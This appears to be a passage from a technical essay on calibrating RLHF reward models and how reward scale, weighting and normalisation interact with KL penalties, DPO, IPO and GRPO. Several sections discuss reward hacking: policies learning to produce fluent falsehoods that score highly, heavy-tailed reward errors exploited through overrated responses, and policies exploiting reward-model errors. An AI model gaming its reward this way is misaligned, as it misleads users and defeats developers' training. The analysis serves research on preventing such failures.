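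A search found no direct comparison of the ordinary, scaled and margin losses on held-out human disagreement. Afsharrad and colleagues compare several losses on the same data, but they measure ranking accuracy and how well the models predict grades.

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could have each of 1,000 held-out pairs judged by 20 annotators drawn at random from a defined population, and keep every vote and grade, including the weak ones. These 20,000 judgements would be fewer than Whitfill and Slocum collected. Researchers would then train the same starting model with each loss on individual votes from other pairs, tuning the learning rate separately for each loss and repeating the runs with several random seeds. They would choose among saved models by ordinary log loss.

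Testing one more version of the scaled loss would show why it changes the probabilities. This version would give every vote on a pair the pair's average weight, instead of weighting each vote by its own grade. In theory, this removes the label-dependent distortion but still emphasises pairs with strong preferences. The researchers should then report each model's error before and after fitting one scale factor. If annotators share the same cut points, the fitting should remove most of the scaled loss's error but leave much of the margin loss's error.

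### Rescaling the reward differences

That scale factor is the simplest repair. Temperature scaling divides every reward difference by a number T before applying the logistic function, and chooses T to minimise log loss on held-out votes:

$$\hat p = \sigma(\Delta/T)$$

With T above 1, every prediction moves toward 50%, but no ranking changes. Some researchers include such a factor from the start. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, for example, Zhou and Biyik (2026) multiply rewards by a parameter that represents how reliably an annotator picks the better option.

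A single T corrects a uniform stretch, such as the factor of about 1.2 from the scaled loss when annotators share cut points, or the factor of 3 from HelpSteer2's filter with three annotators per pair. Fitting T doesn't take much data. With 1,000 votes on pairs that split about 80–20, its standard error is about 6%, small enough to detect a stretch of 1.2.

The type of vote matters more than the number. Fitting to consensus labels would calibrate the model only to those labels, and weighting the fitting loss by preference strength would restore the distortion that the repair should remove. The votes must also come from pairs outside the training set. Afsharrad and colleagues instead used grades from the training pairs to fit cut points after eight epochs of training.

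Platt scaling adds an intercept, so the prediction becomes σ(aΔ + b). If the two responses are in random order, equal scores should give 50%, so b should be zero and Platt scaling is the same as temperature scaling. An intercept would make sense if annotators favoured whichever response they saw first.

*WildReward* (2026) applies Platt scaling to a reward model trained on conversations with real users. It fits a and b on half of one part of RM-Bench and reports a calibration error of 2.76% on the other half. Fitting these two parameters was enough to calibrate the model on that benchmark, but the result doesn't show how well calibrated the model was beforehand or whether the same values would work elsewhere.

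Isotonic regression can correct a distortion of any shape, as long as a larger reward difference still means a larger share of votes. It sorts the pairs by reward difference and fits a curve that never goes down. If equal-sized groups of pairs with differences of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 have win rates of 55%, 63%, 59% and 80%, it averages the middle two and predicts 61% for both.

The margin loss shows why the shape matters. Suppose a network reaches the best difference for every pair under a constant margin of 3. A temperature of about 3 repairs the 80–20 pair but not the others:

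| True share | Prediction after margin training | After dividing by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91.1% | 68% |
| 80% | 98.4% | 80% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 88% |

Isotonic regression could recover all three shares because each reward difference corresponds to exactly one of them. It requires more data, since each part of the curve is estimated from its own votes. A step based on 100 votes has a standard error of 4 percentage points at a true share of 80%, so a detailed curve requires thousands of votes. None of these methods requires knowing which weights or margins the developers used, unlike the analytic correction for class weights in the X-ray study.

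### Pairs with the same reward difference

A repair that uses only the reward difference cannot distinguish two pairs that have the same difference but different true shares. In the earlier example with working code, a pair with a true split of 50–50 had a reward difference of 1.10 and a prediction of 75%. A pair without code and with a true split of 75–25 has the same difference. If the two kinds are equally common, recalibration moves both predictions to 62.5%. The calibration error drops to zero, but each prediction is still off by 12.5 points.

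Baan and colleagues found something similar when they applied temperature scaling to their classifier of sentence pairs. Its calibration error against majority labels fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance between its predictions and the actual split of 100 votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The scaling improved the worst predictions and worsened some of the best. The distance fell so little partly because majority labels were the wrong target, but also because a single temperature can't add information about which sentence pairs people disagree on.

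*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) examines the limits of calibration in a different task, where five annotators rated the severity of cyberbullying comments. After calibration on all the annotators' labels, the model's Brier score was still 0.075 above the estimated lowest achievable value. Training the model itself on those labels reduced that gap by only 0.007. Comments on which fewer than four annotators agreed accounted for 85% of the errors.

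A developer can also use more information in the repair, for example by fitting one temperature for coding prompts and another for everything else. This corrects the distortion in the code example only if the groups match its cause, and each group needs its own votes. As the groups become finer, the repair turns into training a second reward model.

### Responses from an optimised policy

A repair can also stop working when the policy changes. Suppose we take held-out pairs with a reward difference of 1.386. In 95% of them, the responses are ordinary and 83.2% of people agree with the model. In the other 5%, the higher-scoring response is a fluent falsehood that only 20% prefer. The average agreement is 80%, so the model looks calibrated. If the policy then learns to produce such falsehoods until they make up half of these pairs, the average falls to 52%, even though the reward model hasn't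 changed.

Anthropic's researchers limited their calibration result to responses like those in the training data, and reported significant failures when policies reached much higher scores. Accuracy also fell when both responses in a pair scored highly. On a few examples written by people, their models confidently scored a sophisticated but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance.

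LeVine and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much miscalibration a fitted temperature might leave. If their model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence on English summaries was about 87%, and a temperature near 2 would lower that to 72%, matching its accuracy. On translated summaries, the same temperature would give an average confidence of about 71%, but accuracy was only 66%. When the researchers replaced words at random, small changes made calibration worse, but calibration was excellent on heavily garbled responses because the model's confidence dropped. Responses from an optimised policy are fluent, so they may be more like the slightly altered responses.

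They also tried to detect unfamiliar responses with an energy score, −log(e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}), which falls as rewards rise and is supposed to be lower for familiar text. The score ranked translated summaries as less familiar than English ones 73% of the time. It seems poorly suited to detecting unfamiliar responses in RLHF, because a policy that raises its rewards also lowers the energy score, making its responses look more familiar. Whitening, a rescaling of rewards that the next section covers, doesn't solve this either, because it uses no new votes.

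The most direct remedy is to collect votes on the current policy's responses. Meta gathered comparisons weekly while developing Llama 2 and used them to train new reward models. As the policies improved, annotators more often rated the better response only negligibly better or said they were unsure. A developer could use some of each batch to refit the temperature, but this corrects only the average. In the example with fluent falsehoods, the refitted model would assign 52% to every pair with that difference, including the ordinary pairs for which about 80% was correct.

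## Whether the scale of the reward matters under a KL penalty

Policy training uses rewards without converting them to probabilities, so a badly calibrated reward model can still produce a good policy if its errors cancel out during training. The KL penalty's coefficient β can offset errors in the reward's overall scale, because it sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward.

### The optimal policy

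For one prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy produces response y, and π_ref(y) the probability under the reference model. Training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

where the second expectation is the KL divergence from the reference. If we move the reward inside the logarithm, this becomes

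$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

Dividing the denominator by its sum over all responses, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The objective then equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence from π to π\*. That divergence is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so π\* maximizes the objective. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) credits the formula to Rafailov and colleagues (2023).

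For two responses, Z cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}$$

Training adds the reward difference, divided by β, to the reference model's log-odds. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce A and B, and the reward difference is 1.386. With β = 1, the best policy produces A four times as often as B. With β = 0.1, it produces A about a million times as often (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576).

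Multiplying all rewards by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. This holds for the whole objective as well as its maximum, since

$$c\,r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = c\left(r - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

and the factor c outside the brackets only changes the size of the training steps. If the scaled loss multiplies every log-odds by about 1.2, as it does when annotators share cut points, a developer can get the original policy back by raising β from 0.1 to 0.12. For the factor of 3 from HelpSteer2's filter with three annotators, β would have to be 0.3. Developers who choose β by judging the resulting policies make this correction without needing to know the factor. Those who keep β fixed while comparing two reward losses are partly comparing two values of β.

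### Distortions that β cannot absorb

A single β can undo a change to the rewards only if the change multiplies them by the same factor for all responses and prompts. Each prompt can also have its own added constant, which cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. In the earlier 80–20 example with a weight ratio of 2.5, weighting raises the reward difference from 1.386 to 2.303. On a second prompt, where 60% prefer A and both sides feel equally strongly, the difference stays at 0.405. Weighting therefore raises the ratio between the two differences from 3.4 to 5.7, and β can't change that ratio because it scales both differences by the same factor.

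If the reference model is equally likely to produce either response, the best policies are:

| Rewards | β | Odds of A, first prompt | Odds of A, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.1 | 1.05 million to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| Weighted | 0.1 | 10 billion to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| Weighted | 0.166 | 1.05 million to 1 | 11 to 1 |

Raising β to 0.166 corrects the policy's behavior on the first prompt but makes the policy produce B on the second about 8% of the time instead of 1.7%.

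A small β also magnifies the distortion from weighting. A weight ratio of 2.5 adds log 2.5 to the reward difference, which multiplies the policy's odds by 2.5 when β is 1 and by 2.5^10, about 9,500, when β is 0.1. This hardly matters on the first prompt, because the policy would almost never produce B anyway. It matters much more when people are evenly split. In the earlier example with working code, weighting added log 3 to the score of every response that contained it, which multiplies the odds of producing code by 3^10, or 59,049, when β is 0.1. If the reference model includes code in 1% of its responses and people like responses with and without code equally, the best policy includes it 99.8% of the time.

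The same reasoning limits the argument that only the ranking matters. Best-of-n selection gives the same result under any increasing transformation of the rewards, but a KL-penalised policy usually doesn't. In the earlier table with three responses, the rewards were 1.386, 0 and −1, so the gap between A and B was 1.4 times the gap between B and C. Replacing each reward r with e^r keeps the order but makes the first gap 4.7 times the second. This changes how the best policy divides its probability among the three responses, whatever the value of β.

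### Different scales across prompts and reward models

Since β is usually the same for every prompt, the scale of the rewards on each prompt determines how far the policy moves there. When β is large, the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference is approximately the variance of the reward under the reference model, divided by 2β². Tripling the rewards on one prompt should therefore make the KL divergence there about nine times as large.

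The approximation is weaker for smaller β. If two prompts both split 60–40 between responses A and B, with equal reference probabilities, tripling the reward difference on one of them makes the policy's KL divergence from the reference nearly eight times as large on that prompt with β = 1, but only 1.14 times as large with β = 0.1. At the smaller β, the policy already produces A 98% of the time on the other prompt, so a larger reward difference can change little. Real prompts have a vast number of possible responses, so policies seldom get this close to the maximum divergence.

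This could matter for a dataset like HelpSteer3, where one vendor's annotators gave much stronger grades than the vendor that handled the multilingual pairs. If a short training run with the scaled loss leaves larger reward differences on prompts like the first vendor's, the policy will change more on those prompts. For users writing in other languages, the policy would stay closer to the reference model, even if annotators agreed about the winner equally often in both groups.

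Scale also matters when a developer adds rewards from several models. Suppose a helpfulness model scores A above B by 1.386, and a safety model scores B above A by 1.099, which corresponds to 75% of annotators preferring B. The sum favours A by 0.288. If the developer had trained only the safety model with the scaled loss and weights of 1, 3 and 10, its difference would grow by a factor of about 1.45, to 1.59, and the sum would favour B. Tuning β can't reverse this because β applies after the rewards are added. The developer needs to put the rewards on a common scale first, or choose their weights deliberately.

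### When the policy reproduces annotators' preferences

Some developers may want a policy that gives answers in proportion to how many people prefer them. By the log-odds formula, if reward differences are true log-odds, β is 1 and the reference model is equally likely to produce A and B, the policy produces A 80% of the time when 80% of people prefer it. If weighting has multiplied the log-odds by 1.2, β has to be 1.2 to give the same result, which is also the temperature a developer would fit when recalibrating the reward model. If weighting distorts the log-odds unevenly, no single β matches the shares on every prompt.

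Xiao and colleagues argue that the requirement on the reference model is the one that fails in practice. If the reference model produces B nine times as often as A, a policy trained with β = 1 produces A only 31% of the time, even though 80% of people prefer A. If the reference model never produces A, the best policy never produces it either. They call this extreme case preference collapse, and show that replacing the KL divergence with other divergences of the same type doesn't prevent it.

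A small β makes the policy disregard minorities for a different reason. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the majority's choice, even for a 51–49 split. With β = 0.01 and equal reference probabilities, it does so 98% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues' remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses. They prove that the best policy is then proportional to e^r, so it matches the reward model's preferences regardless of the reference model. The coefficient on the bonus has to be exactly 1, so the method depends directly on the scale of the reward.

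This didn't work well at first when applied to whole responses. Most strings of tokens are meaningless, and a reward model can't be relied on to give extremely low scores to strings it wasn't trained on. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way produced unreadable text. The text's perplexity, a measure of unpredictability, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary training with a KL penalty. The researchers therefore kept the KL penalty for text to which the reference model assigns low probability and used the entropy bonus for the rest.

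They tested this version by sampling two responses to each prompt and comparing the policy's relative probabilities with the reward model's. For Llama-2-7B with β = 1, the average KL divergence between them fell from 2.23 to 1.57, and for the smaller model it fell from 1.16 to 0.68. The remaining gap is still wide. For comparison, a policy that always gave the less popular response on a pair that splits 80–20 would have a divergence of 1.61.

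The measure may be part of the problem, because the probability of a response shrinks with every extra token, so one of two sampled responses is often far more probable than the other for reasons unrelated to opinion. Many different texts can also recommend coffee over tea, and representing people's views depends on the total probability of those texts. The test also took the reward model's probabilities as the target, so if a weighted loss had turned 80% into 91%, a policy that matched the reward model perfectly would reproduce the 91%.

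Matching annotators' preference shares is a sensible goal only for some prompts. Xiao and colleagues limit it to questions without a single correct answer. If 20% of annotators mistakenly prefer a wrong answer to an arithmetic question, a policy shouldn't give that answer 20% of the time.

### Near-certain preferences weaken the penalty

Azar, Guo and colleagues (2023) identified a related problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If everyone prefers A to B, the log-odds are infinite, and the best policy never produces B for any β. The KL penalty therefore stops constraining the policy on the pairs where the data look most certain. Large finite differences have a milder effect. With β = 0.1, a 99% majority adds 46 to the policy's log-odds of A over B, and an 80% majority adds 14.

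Most pairs have a single vote and so look unanimous, but early stopping usually keeps a reward model's differences from becoming extreme. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) explains that the formula for the best policy can be inverted to express a reward difference in terms of the policy's probabilities. Let h be how much training has raised the log-odds of the winner against the loser, compared with the reference model. The implied reward difference is βh, and the DPO loss is −log σ(βh).

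DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, but multiplying the DPO loss by preference strength still moves its minimum by the same log(w_A/w_B). At the minimum, h equals the shifted log-odds divided by β, so the weight ratio of 2.5 again multiplies the odds by 9,500 when β is 0.1.

Azar and colleagues proposed a method called IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, give its loss as

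$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where τ is the regularisation coefficient. If a share p of annotators prefers A, the average loss is lowest when the log-odds of A have risen by (p − 0.5)/τ. With τ = 0.1, this is 3 for an 80% majority and only 5 for a unanimous one, so certainty no longer overrides the penalty.

IPO is still sensitive to weights. If we multiply its loss by preference strength, the share p becomes the weighted share, which rises from 80% to 91% in our example. With τ = 0.1, that change multiplies the policy's odds by 3, far less than 9,500. But τ and β aren't directly comparable. In their experiments on human preferences, Kim and colleagues set β to 0.1 for DPO and τ to 0.01 for IPO. With τ = 0.01, the same change in p multiplies the odds by about 55,000.

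### How developers set the scale

Anthropic's researchers used raw reward scores with a KL coefficient of 0.001 in 2022, and thought that the penalty had little effect on most of training. At that value, a KL divergence of 100 reduces the reward by only 0.1. Their helpfulness models were well calibrated, so a difference of 0.1 meant that 52.5% of annotators preferred one response. The best policy under this penalty would have added 1,386 to the log-odds of A in our 80–20 pair. Policies stop far short of that, so how far they move depends largely on the length of training and the learning rate, although in theory β determines it.

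Meta whitened the rewards for Llama 2, which means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The researchers found this important for stability and for balancing the reward against the KL penalty. They set β to 0.01 for their smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. If s is the standard deviation, the part of the objective that depends on the policy is

$$\frac{r}{s} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{s}\,\bigl(r - \beta s\,\mathrm{KL}\bigr)$$

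so a standardised reward with coefficient β is equivalent to the raw reward with coefficient βs. If raw rewards have a standard deviation of 3, a coefficient of 0.01 after whitening is the same as 0.03 before it. Doubling every reward also doubles s, which leaves the whitened rewards unchanged. Whitening therefore removes a uniform stretch automatically. When one mean and one standard deviation apply to a whole batch of prompts, it doesn't change the ratio between any two reward differences, so uneven distortions remain.

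This derivation assumes that only the reward is standardised. Some implementations subtract the KL penalty from the reward and then standardise the result. This divides both by the same number, which doesn't change their relative size, so scaling up the reward does weaken the penalty.

In another approach, a controller adjusts β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes this as common, and *ClaHF* (2026) uses it to train classifiers with preference-based rewards. Multiplying the rewards by 3 would push the policy past the target, and the controller would raise β until the divergence came back down. If training converges, the scale of the reward has no effect on the final policy. But the target applies only to the average divergence across prompts, so if weighting inflates the rewards on some prompts, the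 policy moves further from the reference model on those and less on the rest.

Controlling the KL divergence also doesn't guarantee good responses. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors aren't very rare, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and being no more useful than it. The policy does this by occasionally producing a hugely overrated response. Multiplying rewards by a constant or adding a bounded amount to each response's score, as in the example with working code, can't turn a light tail into a heavy one, but an exponential transformation can, even though it preserves the ranking.

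Both reward models tested appeared to have light tails. For one of them, a search for high-scoring text found a string that the reference model was extremely unlikely to produce. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

The theory also describes the end of training better than the path to it, so setups that are equivalent in theory can still need separate testing. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two procedures. One periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy and keeps β fixed. The other keeps the original reference and divides β by 2, then 3, and so on. If every stage converged, both would produce the same sequence of policies, since each reset adds another r/β to the log-probabilities. In the experiment,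 shrinking β worked better than keeping it fixed without resets, but not as well as resetting the reference. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the policy near the good responses it has already found.

### The policies trained on HelpSteer2

Wang and colleagues trained policies directly on the comparisons with DPO versions of the regular, margin and scaled losses, tuning the KL coefficient separately for each. They also used their best reward model, which combined the scaled loss with extrapolated parameters, to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. At the start of October 2024, the resulting policy had the highest score, 85.0, on Arena Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to difficult prompts.

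Tuning β separately for each loss is the right way to compare them, because β can then offset any uniform scaling of the reward. The Arena Hard result shows that a reward model trained with strength weights can train a very strong policy, but not that the weights helped. Testing that would require training the same policy with an unweighted reward model, tuning β again, and comparing the two policies at similar KL divergences. The test would be more informative if people judged the responses, since the question is whether the weights brought the policy closer to what people prefer.

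### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt and normalises each reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Unlike whitening a whole batch, this gives each prompt its own scale. By the formula above, a prompt whose rewards have standard deviation s has an effective KL coefficient of βs on the scale of the raw reward. With β = 0.1, this coefficient is 0.025 when s is 0.25 and 0.4 when s is 4.

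Kim and colleagues state the opposite in an appendix, where they write that standardising is equivalent to dividing the coefficient by the standard deviation, which would give 0.4 and 0.025 for the same two prompts. The algebra shows that standardising multiplies the coefficient by the standard deviation instead. Dividing large rewards by a large number makes them smaller relative to the penalty, so the policy stays closer to the reference model than with the raw rewards. They also say that this rescaling doesn't change which policies are optimal, but a different coefficient generally gives a different best policy.

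Group standardisation can erase differences in preference strength. Suppose half the group gives response A and half gives B. If the reward difference is 1.386, the standard deviation is 0.693 and the standardised difference is 2. If people split 51–49 and the reward difference is 0.04, the standard deviation is 0.02 and the standardised difference is still 2. The policy gets the same push toward A in both cases. In a group like this, weighting by strength can affect the policy only if it reverses the order of the two responses. With three or more different responses, the standardised rewards still depend on the relative sizes of the gaps, so weighting that distorts some gaps within a prompt more than others still changes those rewards.

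Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt protects against differences in scale between prompts, but it also amplifies noise. If all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, most of the variation in their scores may be error, and dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges it. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) avoids this because it only subtracts the average reward of the other responses. It keeps the original scale, including any distortion from the reward model's training.

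*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) works out the difference between raw and standardised rewards for tasks where a response is either right or wrong. If the starting policy is right with probability p, the best policy's distance from it is about p(1−p)/(2β²) with raw rewards and 1/(2β²) with standardised ones. With raw rewards, the distance is 2.8 times as large for a question the starting policy gets right half the time as for one it gets right 10% of the time. Standardising makes the two distances equal, to a first approximation. The total size of GRPO's updates is still 1.7 times as large for the first question, because it is proportional to the square root of p(1−p).

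They then used that square root to weight questions in a different training method, where a model learns from its own predictions after receiving feedback. On five science and tool-use tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was 3.2 points higher than with equal weights, and also higher than with p(1−p) itself. The tasks didn't involve human preferences, but the result suggests that the weight given to each prompt can affect the final policy, and that stronger emphasis isn't always better.

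### Reward variance and the speed of learning

The spread of the rewards affects how quickly training progresses, as well as the policy it leads to. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses a policy is likely to produce, the policy improves very slowly, even if the ranking is perfect. As the reward variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

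Multiplying every reward by c multiplies the variance by c², so a developer could raise the variance without improving the reward model. Razin and colleagues rule this out by putting all their reward models on the same scale before comparing them. The remaining differences in variance reflect how much of each model's spread separates responses that the policy might give to the same prompt.

They used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained five others on its judgements, with different proportions of responses from the initial policy. They also made a compressed version of the true reward, which kept the ranking but narrowed the gaps. The table shows four of the seven:

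| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on none of the policy's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

Each reward model was used to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO. The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the correlation between a reward model's variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83, and the correlation for an average of variance and accuracy was 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including one designed to have low variance.

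High variance compensated for poor accuracy only temporarily. With the learned models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall as the policy exploited their errors. Policies trained with accurate models also generally reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score for every policy, but it was too inaccurate to produce equally large gains in true reward.

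This favours margins only if they widen the score gaps between responses that the policy is choosing among. Weighting by preference strength may not widen those gaps. In the example with two prompts, it widened only the larger difference. If normalisation then brings that difference back to 1.386, the smaller one shrinks from 0.405 to 0.244. As a policy improves, its responses to a prompt may become more alike, as Meta's annotators found during the development of Llama 2. Close comparisons then matter most for further progress, and a loss that emphasises strong preferences could slow it.
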